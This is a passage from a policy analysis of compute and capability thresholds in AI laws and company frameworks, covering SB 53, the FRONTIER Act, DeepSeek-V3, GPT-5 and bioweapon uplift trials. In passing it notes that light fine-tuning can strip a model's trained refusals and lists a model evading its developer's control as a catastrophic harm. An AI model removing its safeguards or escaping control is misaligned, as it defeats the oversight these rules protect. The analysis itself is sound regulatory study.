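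Outsiders can only estimate which models exceed 10^26. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts put only a few models above that line. Ansari points out that both the EU's threshold and Biden's order relied on developers' self-reported figures. SB 53 grew out of an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called "trust but verify", in which companies disclose their practices and public bodies check them. So far, the checking is weaker than the disclosure. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves the Attorney General to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. As late as November 2026, Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* listed which companies to cover among the choices California faces at the start of implementation.

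### Fine-tuning someone else's model

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes its weights. Another firm downloads the model and fine-tunes it with 10^23 operations, 1/2,000 of the original amount.

Under SB 53, someone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a frontier developer if "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on it to meet the technical specifications for such a model. Suppose a firm uses 10^23 operations to modify a model whose original training run used 2 × 10^26. If only the firm's own operations count, it has used a thousandth of the required amount and is not a frontier developer. But the technical specifications include the original training run. If those operations count toward the firm's total, the total is 2.001 × 10^26 and the firm is a frontier developer.

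The table applies both readings to this firm and to three other cases.

| Case | Own operations | Model's total | Frontier developer if only own operations count? | Frontier developer if the whole history counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer adds 10^23 to its own model of 2 × 10^26 | 2.001 × 10^26 | 2.001 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Firm adds 10^23 to another's model of 2 × 10^26 | 10^23 | 2.001 × 10^26 | No | Yes |
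| Firm adds 2 × 10^25 to another's model of 9 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | No | Yes |
| Firm adds 1.5 × 10^26 to another's model of 2 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

Counting only the firm's own operations fits the words "the person has used" better, and it also fits the legislature's stated wish to spare smaller companies behind the frontier. If a model's whole history counted, a bank with $600 million in revenue that fine-tuned a downloaded model to answer customers' questions would be a large frontier developer and would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The legislature is very unlikely to have intended the law to cover such a bank.

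Under the narrower reading, however, nobody has to publish a transparency report on the fine-tuned model, though it is arguably still a frontier model. The original developer doesn't deploy it, and the firm isn't a frontier developer. A modest amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's trained refusals. In the third case in the table, the model is over the line but neither company has used enough computation to be a frontier developer, so the model may have no responsible developer.

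Under SB 1047, the fine-tuner in the original example would clearly not have become responsible. At the rental price above, 10^23 operations cost about $360,000, far less than the bill's $10 million threshold for fine-tuners. The example is also clear under the EU's one-third rule. California could make SB 53 equally clear by adding a fine-tuning limit in either operations or dollars.

### Which developers are large

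Most of SB 53's duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. The revenue needn't come from AI, so a laboratory inside a large retailer would qualify through the retailer's sales. An independent company that first passed $500 million in March 2027 would not count as large until January 2028.

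California's legislators set the figure at $100 million in an earlier version and later raised it, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The analysis also describes the lighter transparency report for developers below the figure. That report covers details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but it doesn't have to address dangerous capabilities. A laboratory with billions from investors and nothing to sell could therefore train the most capable model in the world and have to publish little more than a product description, although it would still have to report critical safety incidents.

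A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, adds a spending test. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026 (Office of Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a large frontier developer as one that has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding 36 months. For a "very large" developer, which must also hire a licensed outside assessor, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion, respectively.

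*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, welcomes this as a fix for an earlier draft that tested only revenue, and so placed no duties on a well-funded laboratory without sales. Such a laboratory would now have the basic transparency and reporting duties as soon as it crossed the compute line. But only large developers must publish a framework, and a company must meet both the spending and revenue tests to count as one, so a company that had spent $5 billion and earned nothing would still be exempt.

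The bill's definition of spending applies regardless of how a company's accountants classify it, so a company can't stay under the threshold by relabeling expenses. The definition includes spending on security and evaluation, so extra safety work moves a company slightly closer to the heavier duties. It doesn't specify whether the cost of building a data center is "attributable to" AI development. If that cost counts, a company that builds its own data centers could reach $1 billion well before a competitor that rents them.

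### Fifty people and a billion dollars

SB 53's frameworks and incident reports mostly concern "catastrophic risk". The definition requires a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

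- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

New York's definition is nearly identical. Its numbers are exact, but applying them takes judgment. If an attack kills 30 people and seriously injures 25, the natural reading is to add the two groups and get 55, though the definitions do not say what counts as a "serious injury". If a cyberattack costs hospitals $300 million in ruined systems and $900 million in cancelled treatment, the total is over $1 billion, but the lost income may not count as lost property. New York excludes any fall in the value of shares, and the Assembly analysis lists a similar exemption among California's amendments. An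 AI agent that steals $2 million from each of 600 companies causes $1.2 billion in losses if the thefts count as a "single incident", but otherwise each theft is far below the threshold.

Neither state gives a probability. A 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 10,000 people has the same expected number of deaths as a certainty of killing 10. Ten deaths are too few to count as a catastrophe, and the chance of 10,000 deaths counts only if 1 in 1,000 is "material". One developer could reasonably take such a risk seriously in its framework, while another could reasonably dismiss it as remote.

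The wording on causation also matters, and New York's legislators tried several versions. An early New York State Senate text attributed harm by a human attacker to the developer only if the developer's activities had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". The version that passed in 2025 required, among other things, that the attacker's conduct be "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of the developer's activities. The final version uses California's phrase "materially contribute".

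Suppose a model corrects an error in an attacker's laboratory procedure that the attacker would have found alone two weeks later. Under the early wording, a court would have to compare the attack with and without the model, and two weeks might not be a substantial difference. Under "materially contribute", it could ask only whether the correction played a real part in the attack, which it did. Under the 2025 wording, it would focus on whether the developer should have foreseen that this kind of misuse was likely.

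The definition does contain a baseline for information. California and New York exclude risks from information that people can get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer can't excuse a dangerous answer just because an earlier chatbot gave it too. The FRONTIER Act keeps this exclusion, but where the state laws refer to "expert-level" help with weapons, it refers to assistance "that is not publicly available". Help from a free chatbot is arguably publicly available. Once one company had released a model that gave such help, the next company could argue that its own model added no catastrophic risk, even though the exclusion in the same definition doesn't count information from other foundation models.

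Lawyers would defend "foreseeable" and "material" as ordinary legal terms that let courts deal with cases nobody thought to list. That defense is reasonable, since nobody can calculate the probability of an AI-assisted attack precisely enough to put a figure in a statute. But courts usually interpret such words after someone has been harmed, while a developer writing a framework has to interpret them beforehand, without any decided cases about AI catastrophes.

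The FRONTIER Act does include probability in its standard for acceptable risk. The licensed assessors would judge whether a very large developer's precautions ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and size of both. The bill gives no unit for weighing, say, faster drug discovery against a small chance of a biological attack, so two assessors with the same evidence could reach opposite conclusions.

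### Who may change the definitions

The FRONTIER Act copies California's threshold of 10^26 operations and most of its list of what to count, but makes two changes that leave the count less certain. It requires only that the developer trained the model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the specifications, and it omits California's words "the person has used". A firm that fine-tunes a model with 10^23 operations therefore loses its best argument that it is exempt.

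The bill also replaces "other material modifications" with "other substantial modification". It defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a company deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. Releasing weights takes no training computation, so the definition fits poorly in a rule about which computation to add to the training total. It makes more sense elsewhere in the bill, where it determines when a changed model needs a new disclosure.

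A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to write criteria for substantial modifications. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single line in the list of definitions creates the position.

The Under Secretary could also change the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but only upward. The bill requires the official to set each one where it best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest, taking into account advances in algorithms and hardware. But if the official found that such advances had made models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations dangerous, the official would have no power to include them. Lori Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes this rulemaking authority as narrow. Allowing only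 increases protects companies from a regulator that keeps widening its own reach, but it leaves every reduction to Congress.

A 2025 federal bill also had a 10^26 line, but gave Congress even more control over changing the definition. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

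California's legislature also kept the power to change the definition of a covered developer. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust it, but the legislature removed that provision, according to the Assembly analysis. The Department of Technology can only recommend changes, and its first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. It must aim for a definition that covers models at the frontier of AI development, which suggests raising the 10^26 threshold as training runs grow. It must also follow any federal definition as far as that is consistent with SB 53's purposes. In New York, the office that administers the RAISE Act will recommend updates each year from 2028.

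Congress hasn't yet set a federal definition. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Its forerunner, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026. The accompanying news release, carried by Targeted News Service, promised oversight of "the most advanced" AI development.

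## Capable models with little counted training: DeepSeek-V3, GPT-5 and inference

The laws set thresholds for training compute on the assumption that very capable models require a lot of it. Two models cast doubt on that assumption. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, falls below both the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably falls between the two, but it outperformed an older model that probably took more compute to train.

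### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, that comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Mistakenly counting all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, far above the European threshold.

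*The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) rounds V3's training compute to 3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a tenth of what it says GPT-4 took. It also reports that V3 beat all other open-weight models and came within about 10 percentage points of GPT-4o. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI computation, estimates that GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, more than ten times as much as V3.

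The $5.576 million training cost that made V3 famous comes from DeepSeek's technical report. DeepSeek multiplied the 2.788 million chip-hours it used on Nvidia H800s by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The figure covers pre-training, post-training (refining the model after pre-training) and a stage between them that taught the model to handle longer texts. DeepSeek stated that the figure excludes earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries, and it is based on the price of renting the chips rather than buying them.

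The $5.6 million figure is believable as the price of one training run. Epoch AI converts computation into money by dividing the FLOP by the speed the chips achieve in practice, then multiplying the resulting chip-hours by the hourly price. For 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP on H800s running at 35 percent of their 16-bit peak, this gives about 2.65 million chip-hours, or $5.3 million. At 15 percent of the peak, the bottom of the range Epoch assumes for pre-training, the same run would cost $12.4 million. The figure leaves out failed experiments and exploratory research, so people who took it as the price of developing the model from nothing were wrong. The omission makes little difference to a compute threshold, since the EU exempts that work.

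V3 also benefited from distillation. During post-training, DeepSeek trained it on answers from an internal model of its R1 series, which reasons at length before answering. When the company tested the method on an older model, V2.5, scores rose from 74.6 to 83.2 percent on a set of mathematics problems and from 31.1 to 37.4 percent on a coding test. Distillation improved performance in these two subjects, but most of V3's general ability must have come from elsewhere.

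DeepSeek-V3 would probably stay below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP even if its teacher's training counted towards the total, which it doesn't. If the teacher was an entirely separate model that took as much pre-training as V3, plus a fifth more in reinforcement learning, adding all of that would bring V3's total to about 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The total would pass the threshold only if V3 also learned from much larger models and their training counted too. OpenAI alleged in January 2025 that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, and Epoch estimates that GPT-4 alone took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. But no existing rule would add the whole of a competitor's training run to a student model's total.

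### GPT-5 and its larger predecessor

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives GPT-5's training compute as 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP and credits the estimate to Epoch. That is more than six times the European threshold and two thirds of the American one.

*Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its methods, grades each estimate by its 90 percent confidence interval, which is a factor of 3 either way for the best estimates, 10 for the middle grade and 31 for speculative ones. With a factor of 3, GPT-5 took between 2.2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which puts it above the European threshold but on either side of the American one. With a factor of 10, it could also be on either side of the European threshold. Epoch also leaves out the computation used to generate synthetic data, which the EU counts and California may count. GPT-5 would need about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP of it, roughly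 half the estimate, to reach 10^26.

Epoch AI's publications seem inconsistent on whether GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released six months before GPT-5, used more training compute than GPT-5. Epoch's table of large models lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly less than GPT-5, but its *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-4.5 "very likely used more training compute than GPT-5".

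The table's figure is the weaker evidence. Epoch estimated it from GPT-4.5's benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models whose computation it knew. When Epoch tested this method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The figure also can't be used to test whether computation predicts ability, because the method relies on that assumption.

In a later study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If the chips ran at 30 percent of their peak speed, the low ends of these ranges give about 9 × 10^25 FLOP and the high ends about 4 × 10^26. GPT-4.5 therefore probably exceeded the American threshold, while GPT-5, its better successor, probably did not.

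Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training. New reinforcement learning methods then improved post-training enough that a developer could cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch's illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now match the performance that had previously required $200 million and $2 million.

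OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time, experiments and training data than it had, and it was under pressure from competitors. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch analyst Josh You said he believed OpenAI saw GPT-4.5 as worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. According to the same article, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the growth in compute from earlier GPT generations.

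The comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 covers only each model's final training run. Epoch thinks OpenAI probably used more computation to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, because projections put OpenAI's spending on research computation at about $9 billion in 2025, up from $5 billion in 2024. Under a threshold that counted computation for the whole project, GPT-5 would probably have had a higher total than GPT-4.5.

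GPT-5 may be an exception, since Epoch predicted in the same article that OpenAI's next flagship would take more computation than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run Epoch AI names is that of xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26. A developer that started at that level and kept to the trend would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 by the summer of 2026, 25 times the American threshold. This is an extrapolation, not a measurement of any 2026 model, but it suggests that the largest new models are well over both thresholds and that the doubtful cases are the smaller models.

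### Where the extra ability comes from

When legislators drafted the EU AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to an article by Epoch AI and policy staff at Google DeepMind, a company the thresholds cover. A larger compute count then nearly always meant a larger model trained on more data. Three developments have since weakened this link, and each affects the count differently.

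Reinforcement learning improves a model's abilities much more per operation than further pre-training does, at least at first. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions and 50 percent on hard mathematics problems, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 77 and 95 percent. Epoch's best guess is that o1 started from GPT-4o and that the extra training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Part of the gain came from running o1 for longer on each question. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which started from V3's base model, went from 10 to 71 percent on a mathematics competition after 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning that took a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

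But the laws do count reinforcement learning, so this gap should narrow as developers do more of it. Epoch estimates that the computation used for reasoning training grew about tenfold every three to five months. If it starts at 1 percent of pre-training and grows tenfold every four months, it matches pre-training after eight months. At that point, tripling it would roughly double the total count. Kourabi and Patel (2026), who analyze the chip industry, reported in January that the leading laboratories were concentrating on this kind of scaling. According to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, the software company Cursor disclosed that post-training its coding model Composer 1.5 took more computation than pre-training the base model.

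Distillation differs because the student's count excludes the teacher's training, however large that training is. An early example is DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the computation. Meta used the same approach for the smaller Llama 4 models, which learned from the much larger Behemoth. Epoch raises a similar complaint about reward models, which OpenAI's researchers partly credited for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

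The count excludes inference compute, the computation a finished model uses to answer. A model can use more of it by writing a long chain of reasoning, or by producing many answers and picking the best. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives a pattern that experiments had already found, in which each tenfold increase in inference compute adds about the same number of points to accuracy. Tools can also improve a model's performance without further training. Epoch's example is Claude Code, which makes a Claude model a far better programmer by giving it access to files and other software.

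*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU AI Act, Biden's executive order and Britain's emerging rules, and finds that none attaches a duty to inference. A practical reason is that a model has one training history but can spend a second on one question and a day on the next, and the user often decides how long.

### The four routes

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, by Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, sorts these techniques into four routes by which a capable model could end up below a threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos propose a way for regulators to adjust the count for each route. They also estimate how much training compute each route saves, except for fine-tuning.

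| Route | Estimated saving in training compute | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Not estimated as a saving | Count it once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute |
| Reusing a model, for example by distillation | Up to about 10 times | Cover the new model if its teacher was over the line, or lower the threshold tenfold |
| Expanding a smaller model into a larger one | 20 to 76 percent | Lower the threshold to between a half and a fifth of its usual level |
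| Extra inference compute | About 100 times, for 100 to 1,000 times as much inference | Convert the extra inference into training compute and add it |

The 15 percent rule is based on a published scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error to its training compute. By that formula, 14.4 percent more computation cuts the error by 2 percent, the smallest improvement that can be distinguished from random variation between training runs. Pistillo and Villalobos want the rule to exclude routine fine-tuning, which often adds less than 1 percent, and to cover changes that amount to retraining, whether a developer makes them all at once or in stages. But the scaling law describes pre-training. If Epoch is right that o1 needed less than a tenth of GPT-4o's computation, the rule would not have covered one of the largest jumps in ability of recent years.

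Their tenfold figure for distillation looks high. Some of the evidence compares the size of a student with the size of its teacher, and a student a tenth as large isn't necessarily as good. In their comparisons at equal performance, the best distilled models needed 60 percent less computation than ordinary ones, a 2.5-fold reduction. Lowering the EU threshold tenfold for distilled models would cover all those above 10^24 FLOP, including V3 but also many that nobody considers advanced.

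In theory, the inference route saves the most training compute. As a rough example, take a model with P parameters trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb. Its training compute is 6 × P × 20P, or 120P² FLOP, and generating one token takes about 2P FLOP. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP therefore has about 91 billion parameters and uses 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP per token. If it writes 1,000 answers to each question and keeps the best, it uses 1.8 × 10^14 FLOP per token of the final answer. By Pistillo and Villalobos's estimate, that can make it as good as a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, so they would count it as a 10^26 FLOP model.

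The smaller model saves compute in training but uses more to answer each question. The model trained with 10^26 FLOP uses about 1.8 × 10^12 operations per token, a hundredth as much as the smaller model with its 1,000 attempts. After about 550 billion tokens of answers, the smaller model's extra inference compute equals what it saved in training. A service with a million users who each receive 10,000 tokens a day would reach that point in under two months, so this is a poor way to run a popular chatbot. Ten people with a few very hard questions would never reach it. When regulators worry about weapons and cyberattacks, they are worried about a handful of determined users, so the extra compute per answer is less reassuring than it first seems.

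Using more inference compute also has technical limits. Outside mathematics and coding, the gains usually level off after compute has increased by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Picking the best of 1,000 answers also requires a way to recognize it, which is easy for a program that either runs or crashes but hard for a laboratory protocol.

### Thrift or gaming

A developer games a threshold if it would have trained the model differently if the rule did not exist. Every technique in the table also saves money or makes a model faster, so a developer's motive can't be inferred from its use of a technique alone. Distilled models, for example, are cheaper to run, and a company that already has a good small model has strong reason to build on it.

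Pistillo and Villalobos describe what developers might do, but they name no company that has done it to escape a rule. They quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who warned that the EU's threshold gives companies an incentive to optimize models to fall below it without making them less dangerous. That incentive is a reason to look for gaming, but it doesn't show that any has occurred.

The timing of DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 also makes it less likely that their developers were gaming the thresholds. DeepSeek published V3 about seven months before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began, and American export controls kept it from buying Nvidia's best chips, which was reason enough to economize on compute. GPT-5 is above the EU threshold by most readings of the estimate, so its smaller training run gave OpenAI no regulatory advantage there. In the US, Biden's reporting order no longer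 applied when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and California's SB 53 was still a bill. The reasons Epoch gives for the smaller training run are all commercial.

The best evidence that a developer had gamed the 10^25 FLOP threshold would be internal messages, or a training run that stopped at 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP for no technical reason. A cluster of models just below the threshold would also suggest gaming, but outsiders can hardly detect one. Epoch AI has identified 33 models above the threshold and another 22 that it can't confidently place on either side, and its benchmark-based estimates are too rough to tell 0.9 × 10^25 from 1.5 × 10^25. A model can also fall just below the threshold without any gaming. Epoch describes Llama 3 70B as just under it, yet a few months later Meta released another model in the same family that used nearly four times the threshold.

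Developers' compute figures would help if developers stated what the figures include. *Thomson (2026)*, a report on two continually trained models, applies the Commission's hardware formula to each training stage and arrives at 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for the larger model. It also gives a ceiling of 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP, the most the chips could have performed at full speed, which is useful because it doesn't depend on an assumed utilization. The base model's training compute still needs to be checked, since the EU would add it to the total. If the base model took as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, the total would be about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, eight times the published figure but still far below the EU's 10^25 threshold.

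Most of this evidence comes from a period when crossing a threshold had few consequences. The Commission has been able to fine developers only since August 2026, and SB 53 took effect that January. If developers game the thresholds, they are more likely to do so with models they are planning now than to have done so with V3 or GPT-5. For someone worried about a dangerous model, though, the developer's motive matters less than the result, because a model that falls outside scrutiny is just as capable whether the developer was trying to save money or to avoid the rules.

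### Hooker against Heim and Koessler

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker made the broadest case against these rules in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Pistillo and Villalobos quote her as saying that many techniques greatly improve performance but are "completely ignored by compute thresholds since they don't contribute to training FLOP". Ansari summarizes her as arguing that the relationship between training compute and risk can change, and that more compute does not always mean more risk, so a fixed threshold will soon be obsolete.

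Heim and Koessler replied the same year, arguing that Hooker had misjudged the purpose of the thresholds. If compute is used only to select models for closer examination, it can be useful even when it doesn't predict a model's exact ability. They also argued that compute thresholds are hard to circumvent, because a developer that trains with less compute will generally get a weaker and therefore safer model. They considered the savings from better algorithms to be gradual progress, not circumvention.

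Evidence about training from the two years since supports Hooker. Heim and Koessler wanted to leave out post-training partly because it used little computation, usually about 1 percent as much as pre-training and at most about 14 percent in the large cases they knew. R1 exceeded 14 percent within a year, and Composer 1.5 exceeded it several times over. The change was also abrupt. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. A tenfold cut in pre-training from reasoning methods therefore equals one to three years of ordinary progress, and it reached the market within months.

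R1 is the hardest case for using a compute threshold as a first filter. Training it, including reinforcement learning, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, 40 percent of the European threshold. DeepSeek reported results comparable to those of OpenAI's o1, then among the best models. The EU presumes high-impact capabilities only above that threshold, so the presumption would not have covered R1, one of the few models that arguably had them.

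Heim and Koessler's defense still holds for most of the frontier, and no other measure that a regulator could apply before a model exists has done better than training computation. Despite its criticism, Epoch expects the most capable models to keep coming from the developers that spend the most on computation. It also notes that companies allocate computation before training and that auditors can check it afterwards. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 all exceed the European threshold on Epoch's central estimates.

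A compute threshold may also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count (2025)* forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10^26. Raising the European threshold to 10^26 would roughly halve the regulator's list, but it would probably also exclude GPT-5, along with R1 and V3.

Heim and Koessler anticipated this and recommended adding capability tests and user counts once compute became a worse proxy. EU law already allows this, because the Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk (2026)* urges the Commission to designate ESM3, a protein-design model trained with about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold.

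## "Significantly help": measuring uplift towards biological weapons

Capability thresholds avoid these counting problems but have a different weakness. The leading companies use a word or two to express how much a model may help a would-be weapon maker before stronger safeguards apply.

Most of the thresholds AI developers set for biological weapons concern help to amateurs in making known weapons. Many people have a science degree, but hardly any of them could make such a weapon alone. A model that enabled them to do so would multiply the number of possible attackers, even if it taught experts nothing.

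### Four companies' wording

The table breaks down the thresholds for known weapons in Anthropic's policy (July 2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025), and Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February 2025).

| Company | Person helped | Baseline | Outcome | Amount of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | None in the threshold | Making or obtaining a weapon that could do catastrophic damage, and deploying it | "Significantly help" |
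| OpenAI ("High") | Novices with a basic relevant background | Tools available in 2021 | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | "Meaningful" assistance |
| Google DeepMind | Someone with few resources | None in the threshold | Causing an event with mass casualties | "Substantial" increase in ability |
| Meta ("Critical") | Varies by scenario, but includes people of low or moderate skill | Implied by "uniquely" | Carrying out a scenario that ends in catastrophe | "Uniquely enable" |

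The companies' thresholds describe different people. A wealthy amateur fits Anthropic's and OpenAI's descriptions but not Google DeepMind's, while a virologist with no money fits only Google DeepMind's. In September 2025, Google DeepMind widened its threshold to people with low to medium resources and changed its measure from the increase in ability to additional expected harm. Expected harm is the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage, so the newer version also requires an estimate of how many people would attempt one.

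A model that helps someone make a weapon but not use it could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Anthropic's, which requires help with both making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it. However, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the threshold both as help to "create/obtain and deploy" weapons and as help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" them. Under the second wording, help at a single stage is enough.

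Meta's wording, "uniquely enable", sets the highest bar if read literally. Suppose 10 in 100 amateurs could succeed without a model and 25 in 100 with it. That looks like significant help, but the model doesn't uniquely enable anything, because some amateurs could succeed without it. If nobody could succeed alone and 5 in 100 could with the model, it would uniquely enable those five. Meta has a lower tier for models that would help significantly but not enable an attack.

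Anthropic also applies "significantly" to the likelihood of harm. Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using or stealing the model. This likelihood depends on how many people want to cause harm as well as on their ability to do so, which is what the threshold is about.

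### Ratios, points and steps

Even when the person, baseline and outcome are settled, "significantly" could mean a large ratio between success rates or a large difference between them. Suppose that in a hypothetical trial of a harmless stand-in task, one model raises the success rate from 10 to 25 percent, a ratio of 2.5 and a gain of 15 percentage points. In another trial, a second model raises it from 50 to 80 percent, a ratio of 1.6 and a gain of 30 points. A company that set its threshold at a doubling of the success rate would flag only the first model, while one that set it at a 20-point gain would flag only the second.

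The gain in points is arguably the right measure if the trial is about as hard as building a real weapon, because it counts additional successes. If 100 people attempt the task, 15 more succeed in one case and 30 more in the other. But building a real weapon is presumably much harder than the trial. Suppose that without AI, 1 real attempt in 1,000 would succeed. If the ratio of 2.5 carries over from the trial, the model raises that to 2.5 in 1,000. If the gain of 15 points carries over, the model raises it to 151 in 1,000. Two analysts with the same data could produce estimates that differ by a factor of 60, with no way to tell from the trial which is right.

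The comparison group's success rate also limits the uplift ratio. If half the group succeeds, a model can at most double that rate, so a test this easy cannot show a fivefold uplift.

Evaluators also have to choose whether to measure uplift on one step or on the whole project. Suppose a project has four independent steps, and a model raises the chance of success at each from 50 to 60 percent. For any single step, the ratio is 1.2 and the gain is 10 points. For all four steps together, the chance of success rises from about 6 percent to 13 percent, so the ratio is 2.1 and the gain is under 7 points. An evaluator who tested the steps separately might call this help modest, while one who tested the whole project might report that the model had doubled the risk.

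### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had to apply its wording to a model that was difficult to classify, Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. Its policy at the time required an affirmative case that a new model was sufficiently far from a threshold. If the company couldn't make that case for the weapons threshold, the model needed a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

One of the main pieces of evidence was an uplift trial, which Anthropic described in the model's system card. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use basic internet resources, and the other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The average score was 25 percent for the control group, 42 percent for users of the smaller Claude Sonnet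 4, and 63 percent for users of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic reported these results as ratios to the control group's average, 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4.

Anthropic had decided that uplift of 2.8 times or less in the trial would keep the risk acceptable, and that uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but Anthropic judged it "sufficiently close" to that figure that it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

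That was a reasonable reading of a small trial. With the control group at 25 percent, a ratio of 2.8 means a score of 70 percent, only 7 points above what Opus 4's users achieved. Anthropic gave a margin of plus or minus 13 points for both groups. If those margins are standard deviations and each group had nine people, a rough 95 percent range for Opus 4's ratio is 1.8 to 3.6, which extends well above 2.8. The same calculation for Sonnet 4 gives about 1.2 to 2.5, entirely below 2.8. Anthropic did rule out the threshold for Sonnet 4, although it noted that the trial had used an earlier and probably weaker version of that model.

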